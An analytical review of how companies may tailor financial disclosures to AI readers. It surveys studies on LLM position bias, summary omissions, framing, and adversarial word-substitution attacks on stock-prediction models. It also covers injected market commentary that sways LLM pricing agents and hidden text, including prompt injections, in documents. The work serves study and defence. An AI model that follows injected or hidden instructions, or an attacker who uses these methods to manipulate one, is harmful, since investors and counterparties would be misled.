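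Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between companies explain these results. But a manager might ignore a question with a machine tag because it looks like spam, not because of how an algorithm would score the reply. The team also registered the study on 6 September, three months after the last conference, which gives little protection against choosing the analysis after seeing the data. The less positive tone is also hard to reconcile with Bar-Hava's theory that AI scrutiny makes companies sound more confident. The registration lists the tone of later mandatory reports among the outcomes, which would be more direct evidence about filings than a chat session is.

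Managers seem to react differently when AI helps a human investor instead of appearing to replace one. In another field experiment, *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025), researchers gave investors AI summaries of annual reports during virtual conference calls. Investors asked 46 percent more questions, and managers gave longer answers.

#### Fewer forecasts after ChatGPT

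Companies can also respond to machine readers by publishing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, a paper that Jeremy Bertomeu of Washington University in St. Louis has presented, examines managers' voluntary forecasts of future results. Its model starts from the fact that LLMs sometimes make things up. If an investor's software may invent a favourable forecast for a company that issued none, the company loses less by staying silent. Investors who know this also discount the real forecasts they see, so a company gains less from issuing one. To test the premise, the researchers asked ChatGPT about companies' forecasts 10,000 times. It often invented a forecast or missed a real one, and these errors, taken together, were more common for companies that had withheld information.

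Unlike Bar-Hava, the researchers had a comparison group, which was made up of companies covered by no analysts with technical skills or degrees. The other companies had at least some such analysts, whom the researchers assumed to use AI more. The two groups issued forecasts at similar rates before ChatGPT. From about a quarter after its launch, companies with technical analysts issued fewer forecasts, a drop equal to 19.8 percent of the average rate in the sample. The drop was larger at companies with foreign operations, where an AI system has more unrelated material that it could mistake for a forecast.

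The weak point is the link between technical analysts and AI use. The survey the researchers cite found that 46 percent of workers with science or engineering degrees used generative AI at work, against 40 percent of those with business, economics or communication degrees. That difference is small for explaining so large an effect. As the researchers acknowledge, companies with technical analysts may also have been more exposed to AI as a business risk, which could make their managers reluctant to forecast. The result covers only how often companies forecast, not whether they changed the wording of what they still published.

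### Filings that models misread

In May 2026 Bloomberg Government reported that some companies were drafting filings so that AI models would be more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. This would be the clearest case of writing for AI, but the article names no company, cites no filing and quotes nobody who had drafted one this way. Its evidence is a classroom exercise by Bradford Levy, which shows that reordering a 10-K can work but not that companies do it.

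Other people in the article say AI makes information harder to bury. Wesley Gray, who runs the asset manager Alpha Architect, said that companies could once hide things deep in a document, "but now everyone has a supercomputer." Levy advised the SEC to think about how managers might try to bias statements for investors who read through AI. The claim about current practice is plausible, since drafters have a motive and the technique is easy to use. Someone could test it by checking whether companies with bad news have moved it towards the middle of their reports since 2022, and whether those with more AI-equipped investors moved it further.

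### Annual reports that ChatGPT can find

*AI-Optimised Reporting* describes a project by USTP (a university of applied sciences in St. Pölten, Austria), the HHL Leipzig Graduate School of Management and the Viennese agency nexxar. Between September and November 2025, about 20 testers gave ChatGPT more than 2,500 prompts on 20 listed European companies. They asked 25 questions about each company, such as how capital spending had changed or what the chief executive earned. The team then sorted more than 24,000 sources that GPT-4o and GPT-5 had used in their answers.

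| Measure | Companies with HTML reports | Companies with PDF reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sources cited | 10,855 | 3,557 |
| Share of sources from outside the company | 7% | 24% |
| Correct answers in a separate fact check | 71% | 54% |

HTML labels each heading and table cell in its code, while a PDF may store only each character's position on the page, leaving software to work out which number belongs to which column. The format also affected how much ChatGPT relied on outside sources. Forvis Mazars reports that for questions about climate risks, these made up 19.1 percent of all sources for companies with PDF reports and 0.2 percent for those with HTML reports.

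The study is informative about ChatGPT's habits, but companies chose their own formats, and those that pay for an online report may also have better websites and clearer writing. The headline claim that HTML reports are three times as visible is based on the ratio of the two citation totals. An online report has many pages that ChatGPT can cite separately, while a PDF is a single file, so some of the difference may come from counting links. The fact check covered only about 200 answers. If these were split evenly between the formats, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points because of sampling error alone. Publishing the same report as either HTML or PDF, chosen at random, would settle much of this.

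Nexxar, which produces online reports for companies, also stands to gain from the numbers, though this doesn't make them wrong. Its chief executive, Eloy Barrantes, presented the results to investor relations staff in IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* and recommended HTML. This advice matters less for US annual reports, which companies already file with the SEC in HTML.

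An HTML report can give a company more control over what ChatGPT tells investors, although helping ChatGPT quote the right dividend is among the least harmful kinds of writing for machines. The fact check compared ChatGPT's answers with the reports, so an answer that repeated a company's flattering account would count as correct. Outside sources include unreliable Reddit posts, but also journalists and data providers who might contradict the company.

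The project also has more recent data on machine readers than the SEC logs that Cao and colleagues used, which stop in 2017. The Leipzig team analysed server records from five companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index. They counted almost five million automated visits to digital reports by more than 100 bots. ChatGPT accounted for over 30 percent of the visits, so the companies could see from their own servers that chatbots were reading their reports.

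### Investor relations staff and their advisers

Surveys show that the people who write to investors have adopted AI quickly. For *Gen-AI in IR 2.0*, Kovarova-Simecek, Koller and colleagues surveyed investor relations departments at 85 listed companies, almost all in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, in November and December 2025. Sixty percent said they used AI, up from 19 percent in 2023. Of the 77 that answered a question about tasks, 73 used it to draft text. In the US, a 2025 National Investor Relations Institute survey, cited by CommPRO, found that nearly 60 percent of practitioners used AI.

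These figures are about writing with AI. Kovarova-Simecek and colleagues come closest to writing for AI when they ask where departments use the technology. Fifty of 75 used it to create content for reports, but only eight used it for sentiment analysis, the obvious way to find out how software might score a draft. About 44 percent could imagine using it for sentiment analysis in future. The sample may be biased, because only 35 percent of the companies contacted took part, and those interested in AI may have been keener to reply. Asked how they would tell investors about their use of AI, 37 percent said they would do so only if the law required it.

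Advisers have started to sell help with writing for AI. Everything PR's *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026) recommends drafting 10-Ks so that AI systems can extract claims and risks cleanly. DFIN (2026), which sells filing software, advises companies to tag data accurately and keep the narrative consistent with the tables. Such advice is evidence of a market for this help, but it doesn't show that many companies follow the advice or that it works.

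Much of the advice companies get would improve a report for any reader. Forvis Mazars tells them to use the same term for the same thing throughout, and to replace "emissions fell significantly" with the amount, the year and the percentage change. Other advice is about managing impressions. IR Impact's *Anatomy of the modern earnings call* (2026) warns executives that trading software will flag words such as "deterioration" and "cautious" in their answers. As evidence, it notes that 45 to 50 percent of companies that beat earnings forecasts still see their shares fall, but that figure is close to chance and doesn't isolate the effect of word choice.

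The most ambitious proposal is in *How to publish a report no one reads*, by the agency Ted & Gustaf, which recommends publishing a designed version of a report for people and a plain-text version for machines. The plain-text version would steer AI answers towards the company's preferred message, tone and "sets of facts". If it left out a risk that the designed version included, an investor who asked a chatbot would learn less about the company than one who opened the PDF.

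## How strategic writing reduces what a text reveals

Economists modeled exaggeration long before chatbots, mostly while studying reported earnings. In their models, readers lose information when companies exaggerate by different amounts and readers can't tell which ones exaggerated most. If investors know that every company overstates its results by the same amount, they can mark all the reports down and still rank the companies correctly.

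### A model of inflated tone

Suppose investors want to know a company's quality, q, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across companies. They see only the tone of its report, t. If the company writes plainly, t equals q. It can also inflate its tone by m, so that t = q + m, at a cost of m²/(2c). This cost includes executives' time, damage to reputation and the risk of a lawsuit. The higher a company's c, the less it costs to inflate its tone by a given amount.

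The reader, which may be a fund's software, gives tone a weight b after subtracting the inflation it expects on average:

score = b × (t − average inflation)

One more unit of inflation adds b to the score and costs m/c. The company therefore inflates until the two are equal, at m = bc.

If c is 3 for every company, the reader can set b to 1, subtract 3 from every report and learn q exactly. Inflating gains the companies nothing, and each loses 1.5 by doing it. But if only one company wrote plainly, it would avoid that loss and score 3 lower, so even honest companies have to inflate to avoid looking worse than they are.

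Now suppose c still averages 3 but varies across companies with a variance of 2, and is unrelated to quality. An upbeat report may come from a good company or from one that inflates cheaply. The reader's best weight is the variance in tone that comes from quality, divided by the total variance in tone:

b = 1/(1 + 2b²)

The weight appears on both sides of the equation because companies respond to it. Solving for the weight gives about 0.59, and tone explains only about 59 percent of the variance in quality. Scores are still right on average, but they are too high for companies that can inflate easily and too low for the rest. A company that refuses to inflate scores about 1.04 lower than an equally good company with average inflation, which is more than one standard deviation of quality.

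Readers learn even less from tone if weak companies find it easier to inflate, or care less about the consequences. With a correlation of −0.5 between q and c, tone would explain only about 35 percent of the variance in quality. If Bar-Hava is right that the worst performers often publish the most upbeat reports, real companies are closer to this case.

### Biased earnings reports

The example simplifies a 2000 model by the accounting researchers Fischer and Verrecchia. In the model, which Nguyen (2015) explains in the lecture slides *Reporting Bias*, a manager knows the company's earnings and can report a biased figure. Investors know how much the manager loses by biasing the report, but not how much the manager wants to move the share price or in which direction. A manager who is about to receive stock options, for example, may want a lower price. Share prices respond less to reported earnings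 when the manager loses less by biasing them and when investors are less sure of the manager's aims.

Managers don't necessarily benefit from being able to bias their reports. If investors are confident that a manager wants a higher price, they discount the report, and the manager still bears the cost of biasing it. On average, managers gain only when investors are quite unsure whether the manager wants the price to go up or down.

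In *How uncertain is the market about managers' reporting objectives?*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues fitted a version of this model to US earnings, share prices and corrections of past accounts from 2003 onwards. They concluded that investors' uncertainty about managers' aims is real but generally small, at 0.5 to 1.9 percent of a company's assets depending on the method. The information lost was larger than this suggests, at roughly half to one standard deviation of the surprise in true earnings. These estimates may be too low for tone, because accounting rules and auditors limit a company's choice of words much less than its reported earnings.

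### Rules that accept or reject

Some machine readers make a yes-or-no decision instead of producing a score. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting applicants, and a "Contestant", who sees the rule and can spend resources to change an application. In the opening example, a school favours children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books.

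The Jury can respond by raising the pass mark. Suppose a lender wants to approve companies whose reports would score above 60 if written plainly. Approval is worth 2 to a company and each extra point costs 0.1, so a company will add up to just under 20 points to pass. The lender therefore sets the pass mark at 80. A company at 61 inflates its report and passes, while a company at 59 finds it too expensive. If every company inflates its report when that is worthwhile, the lender makes no mistakes, but a company at 70 that writes plainly gets rejected.

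This works only because every company faces the same costs. If a company at 50 pays 0.05 per point, it can reach the pass mark of 80 for 1.5 and will do so. If a company at 70 pays 0.25 per point, reaching 80 would cost it 2.5, so it won't try. The lender then approves the worse company and rejects the better one, and moving the pass mark can't fix both errors.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs follow a simple pattern, as they do with books, where going from 50 to 100 costs just the price of the extra books. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to rules that are only locally optimal, which no small change would improve.

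The team also tested its method on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer can easily add words but loses money by removing a web link, since the link is often the point of the message. Their method beat a standard classifier once spammers changed their tips even slightly to avoid detection, even when these assumptions were partly wrong. However, the researchers simulated the spammers' responses, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would adapt.

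### Giving tone less weight than it seems to deserve

In the tone model, 0.59 is the best weight for the reports that companies actually write. But a reader can do better by committing in advance to a lower weight, because companies then inflate less. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, proved this for a general version of the model. With the numbers used here, the best weight to commit to is 0.5:

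| Weight on tone | Reader's approach | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores tone | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | Commits to underweighting tone | 0.375 |
| 0.59 | Uses the best weight for the reports it sees | 0.41 |
| 1 | Takes differences in tone at face value | 2.00 |

Lowering the weight slightly from 0.59 does almost no direct harm, because 0.59 is the best weight for the existing reports and small departures from an optimum make very little difference. The resulting drop in inflation, however, helps immediately. At a weight of 0.5, tone explains 67 percent of the variance in quality. When quality and the ease of inflating are unrelated, the best committed weight is always at least about 79 percent of the weight the reader would otherwise settle on, so the adjustment is fairly modest.

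This commitment is hard to keep. Once companies have written their reports for a weight of 0.5, the best weight for those reports is 0.67, which would cut the error to 0.33. A fund competing with many others has a strong incentive to switch, since its own choice barely affects how companies write. If all the funds switch, companies inflate their reports more and the error rises to 0.41. Frankel and Kartik therefore see underweighting mainly as a policy for a reader with market power, such as a dominant search engine, or as a reason for government to intervene.

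In *Muddled Information* (2019), the same two economists showed that giving more observers access to a signal can make it less informative for the existing ones, because people then have more to gain from manipulating it. A fund that scores annual reports with software may therefore get worse information when other funds start doing the same, even if its own software doesn't change.

A reader with several signals should discount most heavily those that are easiest to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should rely relatively more on the length of a person's credit history than on how much of their credit limit they use, if the history is harder to change. By the same logic, software that rates companies should rely more on audited cash flow than on the adjectives used to describe them.

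If the reader benefits from the behaviour it rewards, it may be better to overweight the signal than to underweight it. For example, software that gives a bonus for clean tables may lead companies to produce more of them, and these are useful even if companies produce them only for the bonus. Frankel and Kartik also consider only rules in which the score rises linearly with the signal, and more complicated rules might do better.

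### Secret rules and changing rules

Companies can learn exactly what to change from a published rule, as they could from the LM dictionary's list of negative words. Hardt and colleagues consider keeping the rule secret an unreliable defense because information leaks, outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, and regulators sometimes require transparency.

A rule that only some companies know can leave the reader worse informed than a published one. Suppose again that c is 3 for every company. The reader learns q exactly if the rule is public, because every company inflates equally, and also if nobody knows it, because nobody inflates. But if half the companies work out the rule, only they inflate, and the reader can't tell which ones they are. The best weight falls to about 0.57, and tone explains only 57 percent of the variance in quality. The companies that work out the rule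 are likely to be those that can afford advisers, so secrecy may also favour large companies over small ones.

Changing the rule frequently also causes problems. Suppose a reader starts by giving tone a weight of 1 and re-estimates the weight after each round of reports. The weight first drops to 0.33. Companies respond by inflating less, which makes tone more informative, so the next estimate rises to 0.82. It then falls to 0.43 and rises to 0.73. The swings shrink as the weight approaches 0.59, which is still higher than the best weight the reader could commit to in advance. Unpredictable changes might slow companies' adaptation, but some would adapt faster than others, making inflation uneven again. Investors would also struggle to compare this year's scores with last year's.

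Another option is to raise the cost of exaggeration. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues that models of this kind have neglected the risk of an audit. In the tone model, doubling every company's cost of inflating would raise the share of quality that tone explains from 59 to 77 percent. Cao and colleagues found that companies changed their wording less in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, which suggests that such costs matter in practice.

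### Silence and invented forecasts

Companies can also withhold information, but investors usually treat silence as a bad sign. If they assumed that silent companies had average news, every company with better news would speak up. Investors would then think less of the companies still silent, and those with the best news would speak up too. In theory, this continues until only the company with the worst news has nothing to gain by speaking.

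*Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, the study of managers' forecasts after ChatGPT, models how AI errors can interrupt this process. In the model, a manager knows the company's prospects and either discloses them truthfully or stays silent. A human reader may miss a forecast but never invents one. An AI reader finds every real forecast, but when the manager stays silent, it invents one, drawn at random from the same range as companies' true prospects. Investors can't tell an invented forecast from a real one unless it is so bad that no company would have published it.

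In one version of the model, companies' prospects are spread evenly between the worst and the best, and human readers never miss a forecast. If humans do all the reading, almost every company discloses. If AI does half the reading, about 29 percent of companies stay silent, hoping the AI will err in their favor. If AI does all the reading, half stay silent.

Such errors were common when the researchers questioned GPT-3.5. It invented a forecast in 61.5 percent of its answers about the 50 companies that hadn't issued one. For the 50 that had, it failed to report the real forecast 23.3 percent of the time. But the model wasn't given documents, so its error rates are a poor guide to tools that first retrieve a company's filings.

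The main test used coverage by technical analysts as a sign of AI use and drew on 9,866 quarterly observations of 1,252 US companies from 2021 to 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, the probability of issuing any forecast in a quarter fell by 6.7 percentage points more at companies with such analysts than at other companies, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The sample average was 33.8 percent. For forecasts of earnings per share, the drop was 5.7 points, or 37 percent of their average probability.

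Some other results also fit the model. At companies with technical analysts, analysts' own estimates moved less in response to managers' forecasts after the launch, as expected if readers had started to discount those forecasts. Share prices absorbed earnings news faster when it came with a forecast, although this result rests on only 215 observations. The researchers found no significant increase in the total information in share prices, perhaps because faster reading made up for the missing forecasts.

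Silent companies with technical analysts also became more highly valued relative to their earnings and assets, which the researchers interpret as investors becoming less suspicious of silence. But technology shares rose sharply in 2023, and companies with technical analysts may be disproportionately technology companies. The study also can't separate the effects of ChatGPT from those of other AI tools that spread after its launch.

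The prediction could reverse as AI improves. In an extension of the model, the AI sometimes recognises that a company has issued no forecast. Investors then know the company chose to stay silent, whereas a human who finds nothing may have missed the announcement. If the AI rarely invents forecasts and human readers often miss real ones, wider use of AI leads companies to disclose more.

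## Changing a model's judgment with true statements

A company raises its score in the tone model by exaggerating, but it may not need to exaggerate to influence an LLM. An LLM's output can also depend on where a fact appears, which of two near-synonyms describes it, how a price is formatted and what else is in the conversation. A company can change all of these while publishing only true statements. The effects vary greatly in size, and one of the best known has shrunk as models have improved.

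### Order in a long document

In Bradford Levy's lab exercise for a University of Chicago course on using AI to process financial information, students rearrange a 10-K without rewriting it. They might bring section seven to the front, Levy told Bloomberg Government. In a standard 10-K, Item 7 is the MD&A, management's own account of the year, so the software would read that account before the risk factors. Other students then try to undo the bias. They could, for example, put the same question to each section separately, or repeat it with the sections in a different order and see whether the answer changes. Levy gave no figures for how often either side succeeds.

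The exercise exploits a weakness known as "lost in the middle". In early tests, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 percentage points when the document containing the answer was in the middle of its input. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether newer models still have this problem. They gave each model a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through five positions. They used 500 questions in each of four languages.

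For questions in English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, but only 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions, gaps of two or three points could largely be chance, although most models still did slightly better when the answer was near the beginning or end. With reasoning switched on, two DeepSeek models had nearly the same accuracy at every position. But in Arabic, DeepSeek-V4 had a 6.2-point gap without reasoning, and in a separate multiple-choice test in Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points depending on which letter marked the correct answer.

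A company that moves bad news to the middle of an English-language filing would therefore gain little against a large current model answering a specific question. It might gain more against a small, fast model with no reasoning step, which a trading agent may use to save time. Open-ended requests are also riskier, because a model asked to "summarise this filing" has to judge what matters, whereas one asked "Did any large customer leave?" has a specific fact to find. Li and colleagues tested only specific questions, using sets of 20 documents instead of full-length filings.

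*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem to return in some form. It analyses the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, before training. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The first tokens can therefore influence the output through many intermediate steps, and the last ones have a short, direct route to it. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. The paper concludes that neglect of the middle is built into the design, and that the first 100 training steps make it relatively worse. But the small gaps that Li and colleagues measured suggest that full training can overcome most of the handicap, at least for simple lookups.

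A company also can't be sure which order would help it. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which some models favoured the beginning of a text and others the end, and the pattern changed as the text got longer. One of those studies found that position hardly mattered in realistic search-and-answer systems, because misleading passages benefited from good positions as much as useful ones did.

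### What summaries leave out and add

A summary has to omit most of a filing, and a model may omit the wrong things if it favours text in certain positions. Drawing heavily on the opening pages might be a sign of this, but companies often put important facts there. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (2024) separated the two explanations by shuffling financial reports before models summarised them. Claude 2's apparent preference for certain positions disappeared, which suggests that it had been selecting important content wherever it appeared. The test is useful for newer models too, since a company has little reason to reorder a filing if the summary includes the same facts after they are moved.

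Summaries can also change a text's tone. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries changed the sentiment or framing in about 26 percent of cases and gave too much weight to the text's opening in about 10 percent. These figures are for general summarisation, not company reports.

A researcher at the forecasting company FutureSearch compared LLM summaries of earnings releases from all S&P 500 companies with high-quality forecasts, then examined the 50 releases that mattered most to those forecasts. The summaries favoured quotes from chief executives, vision statements and product launches, which rarely helped, and often left out duller details that the researcher would have flagged. This is one person's judgment of what matters, but companies could easily exploit the weakness it describes, because they already write the quotes and can state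 a problem in the driest accurate language.

A summary can also keep a fact but lose its qualification. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, call this decontextualisation. They found that LLM summaries of filings and earnings calls could be fluent and factually plausible, yet lead to a different investment decision from the one the full source supported. In the manufacturer's case, a summary might report that the net loss narrowed to $2 million but drop the clause about the customer, and a fact-checker would find nothing false in it. More context can be lost when one agent summarises a filing, a second summarises that summary and a third decides whether to trade. The paper's remedy is to generate several summaries and check their disagreements against the original.

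William Grieser, Anthony Cookson and two colleagues study such errors in "LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error", which they revised in July 2026. As LeCompte (2026), in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, describes the design, four models summarised the risk-factor sections of 10-Ks and the earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers distinguish omission, where information in the source is missing from the summary, from injection, where the model adds something. (Injection in this sense is the model's own error and has nothing to do with an attacker's prompt injection.)

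An investor can catch an added claim by checking each statement in the summary against the filing, but finding an omission requires reading the whole filing. The errors are also systematic, which matters to a fund that scores thousands of filings because random omissions would largely cancel out. If a model regularly drops a certain kind of risk, every company with that risk looks safer than it is, and a company that notices the pattern can describe its problems in terms the model is likely to omit.

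Different models also interpret the same text differently. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from different developers identical instructions to score managers' answers in 1,946 earnings calls on thirteen measures, such as sentiment, clarity and climate risk. The rank correlation between two models averaged only 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings. Analysts and investors didn't disagree more after calls on which the models disagreed, so those texts were probably not unusually ambiguous.

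Low agreement between models makes it harder to tailor a text to them, because an edit that works on one may fail on another. Sentiment is the exception, with an average correlation of 0.85 between models, so a company trying to sway many models at once is most likely to succeed by making its text sound more positive.

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev withdrew *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), their often-cited paper on the benefits of AI summaries, in October 2025, after a co-author tried to replicate key results independently and could not. The paper had reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures were far shorter than the originals but explained share price reactions better. It also reported that the summaries amplified tone, making positive documents more positive and negative ones more negative. Summaries may still help investors, but the paper is no longer evidence for that or for the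 claim about tone.

### Near-synonyms and framing

Trained models come with no list of words to avoid, so researchers use computers to search for substitutions that change a model's output. In an early example, *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that predicted share price movements from tweets and market data. They assumed that an attacker can't edit other people's tweets but can post a near-copy with one word changed. They used the models' internal calculations to choose the tweet and the word, and reversed 12 to 20 percent of the predictions that had been correct. Random substitutions reversed 5 to 12 percent. In a two-year trading simulation, the attack left an investor who started with $10,000 about $3,200 worse off.

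The paper's main example shows how hard it is to preserve meaning. The original tweet mentions details that a company will have "filled in" on Tuesday, and the altered version changes the verb to "exercised in." The new sentence is nonsense, even though the two verbs may be close in a database of word similarities.

*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage attack. The first stage searches for words that push the model towards a different answer, and the second turns the result into fluent text meant to keep the original meaning. The paper reports a 93.4 percent success rate against financial language models such as FinBERT on standard test sets.

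That is far above the 2022 figures, but the two studies attacked different systems in different ways. FinBERT classifies short passages and is much smaller than the LLMs that investors now chat with, so the result may not apply to them. The result also depends on how well the second stage works. If a rewritten sentence sounds more negative to people, a classifier that changes its label is working correctly. The most informative test would have people label the original and rewritten sentences without knowing which was which.

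Ordinary framing, which needs no computer search, also affects larger models. For example, a fund can report that it kept 90 percent of its clients or that it lost 10 percent. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) tested positive and negative versions of the same financial information in ten scenarios, sending 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models. Framing most strongly and consistently affected how the models rated client retention and drawdowns (falls in a portfolio's value from its peak).

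Defining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce it. Having a person restate the information in both positive and negative terms worked best. A second LLM that detected and restructured slanted prompts also helped in most tests, but less. Both methods change the input, so they help only if applied before the model gives its opinion.

### Number formats and market commentary

Software that sets prices for a seller has to read its competitors' prices first. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested whether a competitor could influence such software by changing how the data looked. They simulated markets with two or three firms, each using an LLM to set its price over 300 rounds. The attacker could edit some of the market information that one rival's model received, but not the model or its instructions. There were three kinds of edit:

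- Number format: showing a price in cents, in words or with a different number of decimals.
- Order: listing the firms in a different sequence.
- Commentary: adding a sentence about demand, costs or competitors, with no numbers and no instruction.

The researchers tested nine open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them, and three commercial ones. They measured the outcome by comparing average profits across all firms with two benchmarks:

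profit index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (maximum joint profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means the firms earn what they would under ordinary competition, and 1 means they earn as much as if they had set prices together. Below 0, they earn less than they would under competition. Lee and Park counted a change of more than 0.5 as a successful attack. The table shows results for the commercial models in two-firm markets.

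| Model | No edit | Sentence about weak demand | Prices in words | Firms listed by price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | −0.24 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The sentence about weak demand had by far the largest effect. Among small open-weight models, it lowered the index by 0.72 for Qwen-7B, 2.70 for Mistral-7B, 2.76 for Llama-8B and 3.69 for Gemma-9B. Larger models were not reliably less affected. The drop was 1.88 for Llama-70B, and within the Qwen family it was larger at 14 billion parameters (1.39) than at 7 billion, but only 0.35 at 72 billion.

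The evidence on number format and order is weaker. Each result in the table averages only five runs, and these varied so much that the changes in the last two columns could be chance. Format changes raised Llama-8B's index by 1.28 on average, but the model's average without edits differed by more than that between two experiments with the same stated settings (−1.19 in the main experiment and +0.79 in a later one). Some format edits also changed the information, since rounding a price removes a digit and showing four decimals reveals extra ones.

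The sentence about weak demand was unfounded, since demand never changed in the simulation. Lee and Park treat it as framing because it had no bearing on the best price in their market. Outside the simulation, a manager who heard that demand was weakening might sensibly cut prices, and a model that does the same is responding to a claim, not to presentation. The largest effects in the study are therefore closer to information injection than to reordering or reformatting. Lee and Park did show that the content of the sentence mattered. Neutral sentences in the same place had no statistically significant effect when tested one at a time, although together they lowered Llama-8B's index by 0.74.

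It is also unclear whether a firm would gain from this attack. In two-firm markets, the other firm's price moved 83 to 99 percent as far as the target's. An attacker that gets a rival to cut prices could therefore start a price war and lose money too.

Deleting the added line brought GPT-4o's index back up from −1.88 to 0.08, but in a live market this could discard real news. A price floor and a limit on how quickly the target could change its price worked less well. With these limits, GPT-4o still scored −1.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −1.09, which was worse than its score with no defence.

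### Images with no bearing on the investment

A model can assess an investment soundly and still make a choice that doesn't follow from its assessment. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that gained or lost $10 each time. A good stock gained 75 percent of the time and a bad one 25 percent, and the models had to work out from past results which kind they had.

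The right choice depends on p, the probability that the stock is good. The stock's expected payoff is 5p − 5(1 − p), or 10p − 5, which exceeds $3 only when p is above 80 percent. Starting from even odds, one gain raises p to 75 percent, which isn't enough, and a second raises it to 90 percent.

Before each choice, the model saw an image, such as a marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described the memories the image brought to mind. Although the instructions said the image had nothing to do with the investment, models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive images than after negative ones. Their stated probabilities barely changed and stayed close to the correct values.

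Someone who checks an agent only by asking it for the probability that a company will do well could therefore miss this kind of influence. Zheng found that the models would have earned significantly more by acting strictly on their own stated probabilities. This suggests that, for some tasks, it would be safer to ask the model for an estimate and have ordinary code apply the decision rule. That wouldn't remove the influence entirely, because the images also affected the probabilities when Zheng asked for them immediately after the memory task.

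The effect seems to come from the text the model writes about the image. Once Zheng accounted for how positive the recalled memories were, the image no longer had a significant effect. An ordinary investor wouldn't ask the model for such memories, so a cheerful photograph in an annual report may have a much smaller effect. GPT-5 models were also less affected than older ones. The risk is probably greater for assistants that keep a long conversation or a user's history in context, where unrelated material accumulates without anyone planning it.

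### Where emphasis becomes misleading

Writing has to emphasize some things over others to be readable, but the same choice of emphasis can help one reader and mislead another. If the manufacturer moves its MD&A to the front of the 10-K, a shareholder who reads the whole report reaches the results sooner, while an investor whose model gives the opening too much weight gets a more favorable summary.

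The choice of numbers raises the same problem. A fall in the net loss from $9 million to $2 million is a 78 percent improvement. That percentage helps someone compare the company's progress with a competitor's. But a summary that kept only the percentage would omit the dollar amounts and the news about the customer, which a supplier needs when deciding whether to extend credit.

A company can't reasonably promise that no machine will misread its report. Given Boustanifar and Mansouri's results, some model will probably read almost any passage differently from the others, and models change after a report is published. But the company can test a draft by asking a few people and several models the same set of questions before and after an edit, including unwelcome ones such as whether it has lost a major customer. If the edit makes some readers' answers less accurate, the company can often serve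 both audiences by keeping its results at the front and adding a sentence about the lost customer to the same paragraph.

An edit that leaves people's answers unchanged but makes one model's answer more favourable and less accurate is harder to defend as emphasis.

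## Text that machines read and people cannot see

When a company rearranges its 10-K, people and software still read the same words. Hidden text gives software different words from the ones people see on the page, either by adding invisible words or by keeping the software from recognising visible ones. Courts, journalists and recruiters have caught people using it, but in finance the evidence still comes from simulations.

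### How the page and the extracted text differ

Because extraction software discards most formatting, its output can differ from the visible page in several ways.

- Styling: a setting can keep a passage off the screen or shrink it to nothing, but the characters stay in the file.
- Colour: letters can match their background, as white text on a white page does.
- Metadata: files also carry titles, author fields, comments and descriptions of images, which a reader rarely opens.
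- Look-alike characters: computers store each letter as a number, and the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different numbers although they look the same.

Much hidden text is harmless. Web designers write image descriptions for blind readers, and scanning software adds an invisible layer of text so that people can search a scanned page. The format US companies use to tag their figures for the SEC includes a block of data that browsers don't display. Someone therefore has to read hidden text to judge whether it is manipulative.

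Hidden text can be a prompt injection, such as a command to agree with a legal argument, or evidence for the model to weigh, such as a phrase about layoffs. A cruder method is to hide keywords, as when a job applicant might paste the terms of a job advert into a résumé in white text so that a filter counts them.

Whether hidden text contains an instruction affects which software is vulnerable to it. A word counter can't follow a hidden instruction, but it will count every hidden keyword. Developers train LLMs to ignore commands they find in documents, but a hidden phrase with no command in it looks like ordinary content.

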